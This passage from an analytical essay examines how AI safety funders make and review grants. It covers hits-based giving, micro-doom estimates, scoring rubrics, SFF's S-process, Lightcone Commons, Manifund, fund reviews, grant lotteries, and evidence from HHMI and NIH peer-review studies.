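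The philosopher suggested announcing specific research questions, inviting proposals, setting milestones and perhaps splitting the money between two groups. The commenter feared that an open call in such a young field would lead existing teams to relabel their current work, and preferred long conversations with a few promising groups. That is a plausible objection to the open call, but not to milestones or to asking the expert for a version of the review that hid their identity.

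The philosopher's doubts about MIRI itself were less persuasive. He or she complained in the post that MIRI had published no journal articles since 2015, but other commenters pointed out that computer scientists value conference papers at least as highly. One had roughly compared MIRI's peer-reviewed output per person with that of Norwegian computer scientists and found the two about equal.

### What Reich's defence requires

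Reich's defense of foundations' freedom comes with obligations. In *Just Giving*, he argues that their proper purpose is "discovery," meaning long-term innovation that helps a democracy experiment. He explains in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that governments don't know in advance which policies will work, so society needs someone to try several. Foundations can run the long, risky experiments that politicians and companies avoid, and they will probably try different things because their donors have different interests.

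Reich thinks a foundation should treat its projects as auditions for public support. His best example is Andrew Carnegie's public libraries. Carnegie paid for the buildings on condition that towns contributed some public money, usually 10% a year. Between 1911 and 1917 he helped create more than 1,500 libraries, and after the programme ended, citizens valued them enough to demand that local governments take full responsibility for them.

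Reich wrote in Boston Review that when a foundation's experiment fails, society has "presumably learned something." But if nobody publishes an account of the failed grant, only the people involved can learn from it. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he asked for demanding scientific evaluation instead of anecdotes, public statements of long-term strategy, and regular reviews by other foundation leaders or grantees. He compared foundations to tenured professors, who can spend years on a risky project but still have to get their work past expert reviewers. He wanted peer review to become a norm among foundations without a law requiring it.

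Karnofsky had set a similar standard in 2012. He was happy to fund a project that might fail, provided he could recognise the failure, document it, discuss it publicly and learn from it. He also thought that funders should usually say in advance how they would judge whether a project had gone as hoped, and that most were bad at this. Critics who ask a hits-based funder to report its failures are therefore asking for something its founder once considered essential.

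Reich's defence also assumes that foundations will try different approaches. But Coefficient supplies most of the money in AI safety. If its grantmakers are wrong about which research matters, few other donors are large enough to fund the competing experiments that would reveal the mistake.

The reply to Reich in Boston Review used federal judges as its example of informal pressure. It cited the old joke that the Supreme Court "follows the election returns," and said that research supports it. But the comparison also helps the critics, because judges usually publish reasons for their important decisions, which lawyers and scholars can attack. A funder that publishes only the date, amount and recipient of a grant gives its critics much less to dispute.

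### Which problems come from the policy itself

Even a very careful funder would have some of these problems. Large successes take a long time to appear, so the funder has to make many new grants before it knows how the old ones turned out. But it can still write down what it expects to see after a year or two, and ask why a grant fell short. A funder that doesn't do this learns less than it could under hits-based giving.

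Much of the secrecy is avoidable too. Karnofsky had plausible reasons not to explain every grant to the public, but they apply much less to sharing a grant's internal write-up with a few outside reviewers who have promised confidentiality. He said that Open Philanthropy would share extra information with people it trusted when it had a specific reason to. The public would have to trust the reviewers, but that is easier if the funder doesn't choose them.

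Favouritism is more deeply built into the policy. A funder that does not insist on strong evidence has to rely on somebody's judgement, and most people find it easier to judge ideas and colleagues they already know. The funder can reduce this bias by seeking out applicants it doesn't know and by getting a second opinion from someone unconnected to the applicant. But Karnofsky was unwilling to pass up a possible hit just because his friends had suggested it, so he knowingly accepted some of the advantage that insiders have.

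Whether the charge of unfalsifiability holds depends on what the funder claims. The claim that a few grants produce most of the good does not show whether a particular funder is skilled at finding them. A funder could make a testable prediction, such as that at least one in twenty of its grants will reach a stated goal within ten years, though testing it would require many grants. Karnofsky set no such target, but hits-based giving did not prevent him from setting one.

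## The reply that unprecedented risks cannot be assessed rigorously

Some critics of hits-based giving want targets, milestones and reviews. Defenders reply that these methods make sense for malaria nets but not for AI safety, because the catastrophe that funders hope to prevent has never happened.

### Why nobody can measure the final result

A funder of malaria nets can start with a base rate, or how often something has happened in similar cases. Health researchers know roughly how many children die of malaria in a region each year, and trials show how much nets reduce that number. Nobody has a base rate for AI systems escaping human control and killing most people. If that ever happens, it will probably happen only once, so funders can't learn from one catastrophe how to prevent the next. They can't run trials either because, as NunoSempere (2026) points out in *Thresholds for funding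 existential risk interventions*, nobody can start several copies of the world and try a different approach in each.

Even avoiding catastrophe would be weak evidence that the grants worked. Suppose AI safety funders have together cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. The chance of avoiding catastrophe would then be 90% with the grants and 80% without them. The good outcome would be only 1.125 times as likely with the grants, which is too small a difference to tell us much about whether they worked.

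Waiting for better evidence is also risky. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A foundation can drop a bad grant more easily than a government can repeal a bad law, so the case for acting early is probably stronger for foundations.

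Finally, defenders of hits-based giving argue that measurable targets would pull money towards whatever is easy to count, such as papers, trainees and meetings with politicians. By that standard, a researcher who spends three years on a hard question that probably leads nowhere will do worse than one who publishes ten competent papers, even if the hard question matters far more. A crude target could easily discourage hits, which was Karnofsky's objection to rules of this kind. Critics think a well-designed rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each, would avoid most of this problem.

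### Scoring grants in micro-dooms

Some people in AI safety have tried to estimate the final result anyway. They measure grants in micro-dooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe. A grant that lowered the chance from 10% to 9.9999% would count as one micro-doom. This common unit lets people compare grants for work as different as research, lobbying and training programmes, without first agreeing on how many people might live in the distant future.

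Here is how such an estimate might work for an invented $1 million research grant. The funder multiplies four guesses together:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe without the grant | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that the research produces a working safety method | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Chance that AI companies adopt it in time | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| Share of the risk it then removes | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
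| Micro-dooms averted | 0.16 | 20 | 1,620 |
| Cost per micro-doom | about $6 million | $50,000 | about $600 |

None of these guesses is absurd, and each high guess is only ten times the low one. But multiplying the four together makes the high answer 10,000 times the low one.

The grant might also do harm. If it had a 1% chance of speeding up AI enough to add 0.3 percentage points to the risk, the funder would subtract 30 micro-dooms, and the middle estimate would fall from 20 to minus 10. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* calls this problem "sign uncertainty". Stricter regulation in the United States and Europe, for example, might make AI safer or might shift development to countries with lower safety standards.

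Real estimates vary almost as much as the invented one. NunoSempere estimated the cost of reducing risk through technical safety research by guessing how much the whole AI safety community had achieved, how many people it contained, what they cost and how long they had worked. The result was between $1.8 million and $1.25 billion for each hundredth of a percentage point, or $18,000 to $12.5 million per micro-doom. NunoSempere also proposed that a funder should enthusiastically support anything that costs less than about $54,000 per micro-doom and reject anything that costs more than about $30 million. The estimate therefore runs from a cost that merits enthusiastic support to one within a factor of three of the rejection threshold.

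A forum post, *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, used three simple models to estimate how many micro-dooms one more person's career in the field would avert, and got 10, 49 and 286. The highest estimate came from a model in which 10% of people have 90% of the impact, and in that model the median person averted only 31. A commenter pointed out that two people can agree on how much safer some work will make the next few years and still differ 100-fold on how many micro-dooms it averts, because they disagree about how long the danger will last. If it lasts for centuries, preventing a catastrophe now may only postpone it.

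One manager at the LTFF had favoured comparing grants by micro-dooms per dollar, but by 2025 he had changed his mind. He told the head of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group the fund had turned down, that estimating cost-effectiveness correctly was very difficult and that grantmakers mostly had to make their best qualitative guesses. He believed this was the standard view among grantmakers.

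The head of the advocacy group thought a rough number was still better than none. He also argued that grantmakers who can't estimate a grant's value even to the nearest power of ten don't know enough to pick one grant over another. This second argument goes too far, because two research grants aimed at the same problem share some uncertain inputs, such as the overall chance of catastrophe. Those inputs cancel out in a comparison, so a funder might reasonably think one grant is twice as good as the other without knowing the value of either. Much less cancels out between a research grant and a lobbying campaign, which is the kind of comparison people most wanted micro-dooms for.

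### Three meanings of rigor

The manager's change of mind seems reasonable, but grantmakers can still be rigorous without using micro-dooms. "Rigor" can refer to at least three practices: measuring final outcomes, stating reasons and predictions in advance, and letting someone independent check them. The argument that these risks are unprecedented rebuts only the demand to measure final outcomes.

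Even when a risk is new, a grantmaker can write down why a grant looks good and what should happen if that view is right. In the invented example, nobody will ever observe the overall chance of catastrophe or the share of it that the method removed. But within a few years the funder could check the other two guesses, whether the research produced a method that worked in tests and whether any company was using it. For fellowships, NunoSempere suggests another partial test, comparing the later work of applicants who were barely accepted with that of applicants who narrowly missed out.

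An independent reader can also check an argument about something that hasn't happened. For example, outside specialists read early drafts of the International AI Safety Report, which more than 30 people wrote. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations then reviewed the full draft, as did companies and civil society groups, though the writers kept the final say. A process that large would be excessive for a single grant, but two reviewers with a list of questions could do the same basic job.

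Open Philanthropy's account of its AI governance grants includes a good historical example of studying an unprecedented risk, although the staff used it to show how much technology policy can achieve. In 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking apart with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and no nuclear superpower had collapsed before. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force, which produced a report on the danger of losing control of the weapons. After a briefing on its findings, Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar introduced a law to help former Soviet states secure and dismantle their arsenals. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

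Nobody can say how many thefts or explosions the programme prevented. But the senators could read the report and question its authors, and inspectors could later count warheads. Although the foundations had no base rate for the collapse of a nuclear power, they paid for a written argument that others could test. This is a single success story that a funder chose to tell, so it shows only that such work is possible.

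### What written reasons and outside checks would cost

Defenders have a better argument against written predictions and independent checks, which is that both use up time, candour and speed.

Forecasting the outcomes of a small grant could take several times as long as deciding whether to make it. In an online discussion titled *Do the LTFF fund managers make forecasts about potential outcomes of grants?*, the fund manager Oliver Habryka said that the LTFF had not historically made such forecasts. He had tried forecasting in his work for LessWrong, a discussion site, and a set of forecasts useful enough to judge its performance usually took him at least five to ten hours. NunoSempere estimates that the LTFF spends about one hour on a typical grant.

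Others in the discussion suggested a quicker method, in which a manager predicts whether they will still be very excited about a grant in one, two or ten years. The person who proposed this admitted that managers might talk themselves into staying excited, and preferred to predict the opinion of a trusted outsider who would probably hear about the project anyway. That would take minutes and include a small independent check. It wouldn't show why a grant went wrong, though another manager said that the fund's staff had sometimes informally noted what would convince them that a grant had been a good idea.

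Candour is harder to protect. Coefficient Giving's *Challenges of transparency* has a section headed "information about us is information about grantees". An honest write-up might say that a promising group has a weak manager or that its best researcher may leave. A grantmaker who expects the group to read this will probably soften it, leaving the people who approve the grant less informed. Karnofsky also worried in 2016 that some readers would see Open Philanthropy's AI work as alarmist and others as technology-obsessed, which could damage its reputation with potential staff and partners.

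Confidential review would avoid most of these problems, but the field is so small that many qualified reviewers will know the applicant or compete with them for funding. A reviewer from outside the field would be more independent but might understand the work less well.

Speed has become the defenders' most urgent concern. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of that work says that AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within the next few years. New organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them now than in two years. Coefficient has therefore shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to start an AI safety institute.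 A two-week outside review would have more than doubled that wait, but two weeks is a small part of two years, and Coefficient's reasoning shows mainly that long delays do harm.

A review also costs a much smaller share of a large grant than of a small one. A reviewer who spends 20 hours at $200 an hour costs $4,000, which is 13% of a $30,000 grant to an individual, and hard to justify, but only 0.04% of a $10 million grant. Finding and briefing reviewers would also take staff time, which Coefficient says is the main limit on its growth. Even so, a funder could probably manage this for its largest grants.

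### Why weak feedback makes written reasons matter more

Critics accept that AI safety funders get little feedback, but argue that this makes it more important to examine their reasoning. If a malaria charity has a badly reasoned plan, the figures will eventually show that something is wrong. An AI safety funder may never see such figures, so it has to catch more of its mistakes by checking its reasoning. It can't do that reliably if the reasoning exists only in a grantmaker's memory, because people who know how a project turned out tend to remember having expected it.

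A commenter on the micro-dooms post quoted a 2011 essay that Karnofsky wrote while at GiveWell, years before he wrote about hits-based giving. In it, he warned against relying on formulas whose inputs were mostly guesses. He thought such estimates needed much larger downward adjustments than people usually made because, in his experience, the more GiveWell investigated an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found. This supports the LTFF manager's distrust of micro-dooms, but it also helps the critics, since it suggests that a funder that investigates quickly will miss more of its own unwarranted optimism.

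Written reasons can't settle whether the chance of catastrophe is 3% or 30%, and a grantmaker can write a persuasive case for a bad project. But a reader of the invented estimate above can at least see which guesses matter most and ask where they came from, which isn't possible when a grantmaker writes only "We think this is promising."

In practice, the two sides are closer on documenting grant decisions than on having them independently checked. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 post that Coefficient Giving still hosts, acknowledged that its grant decisions relied crucially on "uncertain, subjective judgments" and introduced its efforts to make them more accurate. Coefficient's grantmakers already write internal cases and record forecasts. Critics mainly lack someone independent who can compare those documents with what happened.

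Review doesn't have to delay a grant. A funder in a hurry can pay first and send the written case for the grant to a reviewer the following week. The review would come too late to stop a bad grant, but it would arrive before the grantee asked for a renewal, which may be many times larger.

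## The case for keeping the risky bets and adding formal checks

Some critics accept that most of a funder's grants may fail but want it to choose them by a more formal procedure. In June 2025, Jason Green-Lowe urged AI safety funders to publish their criteria and score every application against them. He ran the Center for AI Policy, which had just stopped work for lack of money. He had a grievance, because the LTFF, Open Philanthropy, Longview and Macroscopic had all turned the center down in letters he found too vague to learn from. But he also had experience of a very different way to award grants, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $288,000 for his group.

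### How a rubric works

Green-Lowe worked for five years at HomeBase, an organisation that ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. HomeBase announced the budget, goals and scoring rules before anyone applied. A programme that moved people into housing could earn up to 8 points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, 3 for enrolling clients in health insurance and 2 for helping them raise their incomes. Partial success earned partial credit, so a programme that insured two-thirds of its clients would get 2 of the 3 points.

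When HomeBase couldn't count a quality, it described what it wanted in detail and assigned points to each part of the description. A panel of independent judges scored the applications, and HomeBase averaged their scores, ranked the applications by total and published the results. Federal law required all this, but Green-Lowe says that people from churches, hospitals and private foundations considered it normal. A programme could largely work out from its own figures whether it would keep its funding.

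Open Philanthropy had already published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record, strategic judgement and awareness of risks, but it weighed them "holistically" and gave no points. Green-Lowe worried that a grantmaker could mean one thing by strategic judgement in March and another in June without noticing. Written scores would make that harder. They would also let outsiders dispute a funder's priorities. For example, because the funder Ability Central publishes its rubric, he could see that it gave five times as many points for having people with disabilities in leadership as for showing that a project was needed, which he thought was a mistake.

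He didn't want the totals to be binding, so a grantmaker who thought a score was misleading could overrule it after writing down why. Hits-based funders would need that freedom, because adding up points can hide the value of a long shot. Suppose a rubric gives up to ten points for the chance of success and ten for the size of the benefit. A grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths might score 10 and 5, for a total of 15. A grant with a 10% chance of preventing 50,000 deaths has ten times the expected value, but it might score 1 and 10, for a total of 11. A funder that followed the totals would pick the worse grant. It would probably do better to score only what a judge can assess, such as whether the team has the skills its plan requires, and to estimate the chance and size of success separately.

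### Would applicants game the targets?

The usual objection to rubrics is that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim at it (Goodhart's law). One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that if funders scored advocacy groups on their meetings with Congress, the groups might arrange hundreds of pointless meetings with less relevant staff.

Green-Lowe's answer was to score the quality of the meetings too, and to add criteria until they came reasonably close to what the funder cared about. Restaurants know what food inspectors look for, but the easiest way to pass is usually to wash the dishes and throw out the old food. He agreed a one-page checklist would be too weak for a billion-dollar grant, but doubted many applicants would bother to game a five-page rubric for a million dollars.

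The restaurant comparison relies on the well-known link between dirty kitchens and illness. Nobody has shown that holding a given number of good meetings lowers the risk from AI, so an honest group could earn full marks without reducing that risk. Adding criteria makes cheating harder but doesn't correct a badly chosen target.

Still, applicants can also game an informal process. A recommender from an SFF round that gave away $9.6 million later listed what would win an applicant more money, including asking for a lot, fitting the kinds of impact that funders already recognised, and associating with insiders without creating a clear conflict of interest. The recommender thought it better to publish this advice than to leave it known only to insiders.

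A manager at the LTFF told Green-Lowe that he didn't think a single functional fund in the world had formalised criteria. Ability Central and several other foundations publish rubrics, so he was wrong unless he meant that none of them functions well. He also said that the LTFF deliberately employed managers with different principles, which is a better reason not to impose one rubric on all of them. Green-Lowe suggested that each manager could publish their own criteria instead. This manager's criteria were scattered across many forum comments, and he admitted that they would be a pain to stitch together. An applicant who didn't know which manager would read the application would have to piece together several managers' criteria.

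Green-Lowe thought large funders could easily afford the work. Open Philanthropy was giving more than $100 million a year for AI governance, and he calculated that 5% of a typical foundation's overhead on that sum would be at least $600,000, enough to pay a couple of full-time staff. Scoring the applications would take more time.

A rubric would answer the charge of thin investigation well, since grantmakers would have to consider every criterion. It would also let applicants find out what a funder wanted without knowing anyone there. It would supply feedback only if the funder scored its grantees again later, as HomeBase did. The charge of unfalsifiability would remain unless the funder also checked whether high scorers achieved more. Green-Lowe found no major AI safety funder that used such a rubric for most of its AI governance grants.

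### Predictions and votes

Longview has tried a different check, recording predictions when it makes a grant. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, examined some of them for Giving What We Can, which advises donors where to give. For one grant made several years earlier, Longview had forecast key figures for the grantee and discussed what failure might look like. Townsend compared the forecasts with public information and found that the grantee had done at least as well as Longview expected.

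Longview had written two follow-up documents on that grant without fully checking its forecasts. Forecasts were an optional part of its investigations, and it checked them only when it renewed a grant. This is a poor way to learn, because a funder mostly renews grants that went well. If six grants out of ten disappointed Longview and it renewed the other four, it would check only those four and could conclude that it was an excellent forecaster. Checking all ten would take more staff time and would not help applicants whom Longview never considered, but it would address both the lack of feedback and the charge of unfalsifiability.

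At the LTFF, one manager took charge of each application and scored it from −5 to +5. Other managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold, which was between 2 and 2.5 for some time and later rose to 2.9. Voting takes little effort and gives an application some chance of a second opinion. But the managers had no list of factors to score, so Green-Lowe thought the scores were only subjective judgements expressed as numbers.

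Averaging scores also disadvantages the grants that Karnofsky most wanted to protect, which may have only one enthusiastic backer. If the lead manager gave a project +5 and two others gave it +1 and +2, the average would be 2.67, and the LTFF would have rejected it at the higher threshold.

### How the S-process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) avoids this problem by using the S-process (short for "simulation process"), which Tallinn, Habryka and three others developed. According to SFF's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*, the funders agree on four to twelve recommenders for each round and keep the final say over the grants.

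At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender draws a curve for each application they evaluate, showing how much good another dollar would do at each level of funding. Software then gives the recommenders turns at spending, and each turn's money goes to the project where that recommender's curve is currently highest (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). In the $9.6 million round, each turn was worth $1,000.

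Suppose Ana and Ben have $100,000 each. Ana values the first dollar for a research project at 10, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000. She values the first dollar for a training course at 6, falling in the same way to zero at $120,000. The software spends her money on the research until the project has $80,000, when another dollar there is worth 6 to her, the same as the first dollar for the course. It then divides her last $20,000 equally, so she gives $90,000 to the research and $10,000 to the course. Ben thinks the research is worthless and puts all his money into something else, but the research still gets $90,000 from Ana. If Ben had liked it too, his money would have counted towards the same total, and both would have moved on to other projects sooner.

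The recommenders then meet, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves. Meanwhile, the funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, and these curves determine how much money each recommender directs. In the $9.6 million round, the most influential recommender directed about twice as much as the least influential. The funder can also adjust the final amounts.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has since added a simulated recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes only $3.58 million of the $34.33 million recommended that year to the simulated recommender. None of that money went to the research institute MIRI, though human recommenders gave MIRI $1.607 million. The human recommenders may already have met most of the funding need that the averaged curves implied.

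MIRI's grant also illustrates how SFF handles conflicts of interest. In the $9.6 million round, recommenders declared their conflicts at the start and the group voted on them. Anyone with a conflict could not fund the applicant and could join the discussion only to answer questions about it. In 2025 MIRI's president, Nate Soares, was one of six recommenders in SFF's Main Track, which gave MIRI $46,000. The other $1.56 million came from a separate panel of three recommenders, the Freedom Track. A rule like this can stop people from funding their own employer, but not from favouring people who think as they do. In the $9.6 million round, most of the money went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding, although SFF has no formal tie to that movement.

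Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, which SFF then marks with an asterisk. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for a company called Ovelle Bio and marked the recommendation with two asterisks. Recommenders may also publish their own curves and notes if they protect the privacy of applicants and anonymous colleagues.

Because a project needs only one enthusiastic recommender, the S-process suits unusual ideas but protects only weakly against harmful ones. Suppose each of twelve recommenders independently has a 5% chance of mistaking a harmful project for an excellent one. The chance that at least one of them makes this mistake is about 46%. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse. The discussions may catch the mistake, and the funder can refuse to pay, but the algorithm doesn't let the other recommenders veto the project.

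The curves can also distort decisions. In the $9.6 million round they were straight lines by default, which favoured applicants who asked for more than they needed. Suppose a project needs $200,000, and a recommender's budget runs out when another dollar elsewhere is worth half as much as this project's first dollar. If the recommender enters $200,000 as the most the project could use, the project gets $100,000. If the applicant persuades the recommender to enter $400,000, the project gets the full $200,000 it needs. Recommenders could bend the line to correct for this, but one of them said the adjustments did not come close to fixing it.

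A recommender in the 2026 round had wider complaints. The post *SFF is very suboptimal* describes software that sometimes deleted notes, and work that took much longer than the promised 30 hours. The writer thought they had read none of the roughly 200 applications in full. A colleague's curves implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, until the writer objected and the colleague changed them. Applicants waited five months for a decision. SFF's operators replied that recommenders had to form opinions on only 50 applications and that individual grantors had approved more than $8 million in faster grants that April and May.

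The writer still estimated that SFF's grants produced more than half the value a better system would get from the same budget. But nobody was responsible for following applicants from year to year, which is a serious gap in feedback. Someone familiar with SFF responded to a companion post, *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, by noting that three to six recommenders usually return each year and that permanent staff also carry knowledge over. That continuity helps, but it doesn't replace checking what happened to last year's grants.

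The S-process therefore partly answers the charge of favouritism, because it gives several people with different tastes real power over the money. It leaves the other charges largely unanswered. Hurried recommenders can investigate as thinly as anyone, and the success of their earlier picks affects the allocation only if the funder considers it. According to Habryka, SFF and a related programme have distributed over $100 million with this kind of software, but that hasn't shown that the S-process finds more hits than an ordinary foundation would.

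### Lightcone Commons and Manifund

In a podcast with Austin on funding and incubating projects, Habryka argued that rich donors often let an old friend handle their giving because they can't tell which strangers to trust. He wanted a system that needed less trust, and in July 2026 he announced Lightcone Commons, a platform for anyone who gives away at least $100,000 a year.

On Lightcone Commons, each evaluator ranks projects in the order they would fund them and says how much each should get before money goes to the next. Donors can rank projects themselves, rank the evaluators they trust, or do both. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose one donor has $1 million and would give a project up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would give up to $150,000. They share the first $100,000, paying $25,000 and $75,000,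 and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

Evaluators earn 2% of the money they direct, and the platform takes another 3%. On a $20 million round, the two fees would total $1 million before any discounts for large donors. New evaluators can expect to spend at least 40 to 50 hours at the start, then 20 to 30 hours per round.

Habryka's main argument for the system is that rival evaluators will criticise each other, whereas staff at a foundation share a reputation and so have a reason to show its donor a united front. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy* raises the opposite worry, that evaluators who compete for a donor's money will say what the donor wants to hear. Both effects seem plausible, and a 2% fee adds to the temptation to please the donor. The post also points out that an evaluator can't easily attach conditions to a grant or keep one person responsible for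 each grantee, as a foundation can.

The platform includes one quick form of feedback. A donor can give someone a budget for immediate grants. If that person gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round awards to the project refills their budget. If the round awards it nothing, they normally have less to give away next time. An unpopular choice can therefore reduce a grantor's budget within months, but this feedback reflects whether other evaluators like the project, not whether it worked. It may also discourage unusual bets whose value only one person can see.

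Lightcone Commons asks evaluators to explain their rankings but doesn't require it, and it has no compulsory rubric. Donors can see most of the evaluations, but the default settings hide them from applicants, so a rejected group might learn as little as Green-Lowe did. Habryka chooses the evaluators unless a donor brings one, so strangers depend on his judgement or the donor's. The first recommendations were due in October 2026, so any resulting grants are too recent to show whether the evaluators are any good.

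Manifund, which Austin Chen founded in 2023, relies more on making its decisions public. It gives individuals, called regrantors, budgets to make grants on their own judgement. Everything on the platform is public, and a grant can go through in days. In 2025 it moved about $6 million in 234 grants, averaging roughly $26,000. Outsiders can look up who funded a project and question the decision, which makes favouritism and careless reasoning easier to spot. But a regrantor acting alone can still choose people they know, and will probably be less frank about a grantee's weaknesses in public. Publishing a decision also creates no feedback unless someone later checks how the project turned out.

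### Reviewing the funds

An outsider can also review a fund as a whole, as Townsend did with Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2023. Giving What We Can spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it reviewed, which would cost $16,000 at $200 an hour. Townsend read internal documents, including the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants, and looked for gaps in the arguments. He was impressed by how clearly Longview set out the case against its own grants, but found some investigations much less thorough than others.

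Townsend acknowledged the review's weaknesses. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022 and wrote its public reports until partway through the review. Longview withheld some confidential material, and neither researcher had deep expertise in the subject. Townsend saw only one grant that Longview had considered thoroughly but did not fund, so he could hardly tell whether it was overlooking good applicants from outside its network.

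The review compared Longview's fund with the LTFF and concluded that the LTFF had more room to improve its procedures. But Townsend found no justifiable reason to think an extra dollar would do more good at one than at the other. Giving What We Can recommended both and planned to split the budget of one of its own funds equally between them. This kind of review can expose thin investigation, and the reviewer can reduce a fund's donations by sending donors elsewhere. Reviewers have much less power over Coefficient Giving, which doesn't depend on small donors.

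### Drawing lots

Some research funders have gone further and made part of the decision at random. In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak applications and then draw lots among the rest. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used this method for grants to unconventional health research. The Volkswagen Foundation in Germany tried a mixed version, in which a jury chose its favourites and further winners were drawn at random from the other good applications. The mixed version fits hits-based giving better because grantmakers can still back a project they find exceptional.

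Lotteries are a strong safeguard against favouritism among applicants of similar quality, since a friend at the fund can't influence the draw, although a friend can still help someone get into it. A draw also saves the hours reviewers would spend arguing over close cases, but they lose whatever they might have learned by arguing.

Lotteries can also give a fund unusually good feedback. Suppose a fund has 100 borderline applications from people who want to start careers in AI safety, and it funds 50 of them at random. If 30 of the winners and 15 of the losers are working in the field two years later, the grants probably made a difference, because the two groups were alike before the draw. The fund could test its claims about borderline grants this way, but not its claims about hits, because if only one project in a hundred becomes a hit, each group of 50 would most likely contain none.

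AI safety funders have rarely used chance to choose grants. Tallinn has used it at an earlier stage, to help choose SFF's recommenders from among his candidates.

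## Does tolerating failure produce more breakthroughs?

Karnofsky assumed that a funder willing to accept many failures would also find more hits, but his critics suspect that it would mostly fund more failures. AI safety grants can't settle this yet, because few of their results are easy to count. But economists have studied similar questions in medical science, where they can count papers and citations, and in venture capital, where they can count the companies that made money.

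### What the Hughes institute tolerated

The most direct test is *Incentives and Creativity*, a 2009 working paper by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso that compares two ways of funding American biomedical research. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, appoints scientists for five years at a time and lets them change direction as they see fit. Most other leading scientists depend on the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Its standard grants usually last three to five years and pay for a project that the applicant describes in advance.

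The economists followed 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed in the mid-1990s and 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose earlier records most resembled those of the Hughes scientists, then measured how each group's output changed. A Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the top 1% most cited by 96%.

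The Hughes scientists also published about a third more flops, meaning papers that did worse than the least-cited work from before their appointment. Their total output grew by roughly the same proportion, so flops were no larger a share of their work than before. Karnofsky would predict more hits and more failures together. The study is good evidence that the Hughes scheme produced more hits, but weaker evidence that it did so by getting scientists to fail more often.

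Hughes still reviewed its scientists near the end of each five-year term. A panel of eminent researchers examined their work and gave them detailed feedback, and Hughes could decline to renew their appointments. It was fairly lenient at the first review, and when it ended an appointment, it phased out the money over about two years. Azoulay told MIT News that a researcher "has to believe that short-term failure will not be punished," but failure over a longer period could lead Hughes to end a scientist's funding.

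Manso's separate theory of how to reward people for trying new things also includes timely feedback. Tolerance for failure encourages people to try an untested method, and feedback helps them decide whether to continue or go back to what already works. This supports both Karnofsky's reluctance to demand early proof and the critics who want someone independent to examine the results later. Coefficient often pays for one more year when it declines a renewal, which gives its grantees a little of the security Hughes offered, but it has no equivalent of the Hughes panel.

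The study is a limited guide to AI safety. Hughes chose scientists who had already done outstanding work, whereas some of the best-known AI safety grants went to beginners, such as the students who started MATS. Hughes scientists also gained money and prestige along with their freedom, so the economists could not tell how much of the improvement came from tolerating failure alone.

### How well reviewers pick winners

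Tolerating failure is more useful to a funder that can tell which long shots deserve the money. The NIH asks panels of scientists to score applications, and it generally funds them in order of score until the money runs out. Danielle Li and Leila Agha tested whether those scores predicted results, using 137,215 standard NIH grants from 1980 to 2008.

Li and Agha compared grants in the same field and year, and adjusted for the applicant's past papers, experience, earlier grants and institution. A percentile score about ten points worse was still associated with 7% fewer papers and 15% fewer citations. The panels had therefore noticed something about the proposals that the applicants' CVs didn't show.

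The difference was larger for hits. A score ten points worse went with 22% fewer papers in the most-cited 0.1%. The panels did not help screen out weak work, since grants with better scores produced slightly more papers in the bottom half by citations. The finding on hits is in tension with Karnofsky's view that decisions by many people are unlikely to be exceptional. But Li and Agha studied only funded applications, so they could not directly check whether the panels had rejected even better ideas.

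They also found some support for letting staff overrule a panel. NIH staff had funded about 1% of the grants despite scores worse than 50, which would normally have ruled them out. These grants did better than would be expected from their scores. But staff did this very rarely, and presumably only when they had a strong reason, so a foundation that lets its grantmakers decide nearly everything shouldn't expect the same success from each decision.

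In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within that group, the score explained only about 1% of the variation in citations. If one grant were picked at random from the more-cited half and another from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

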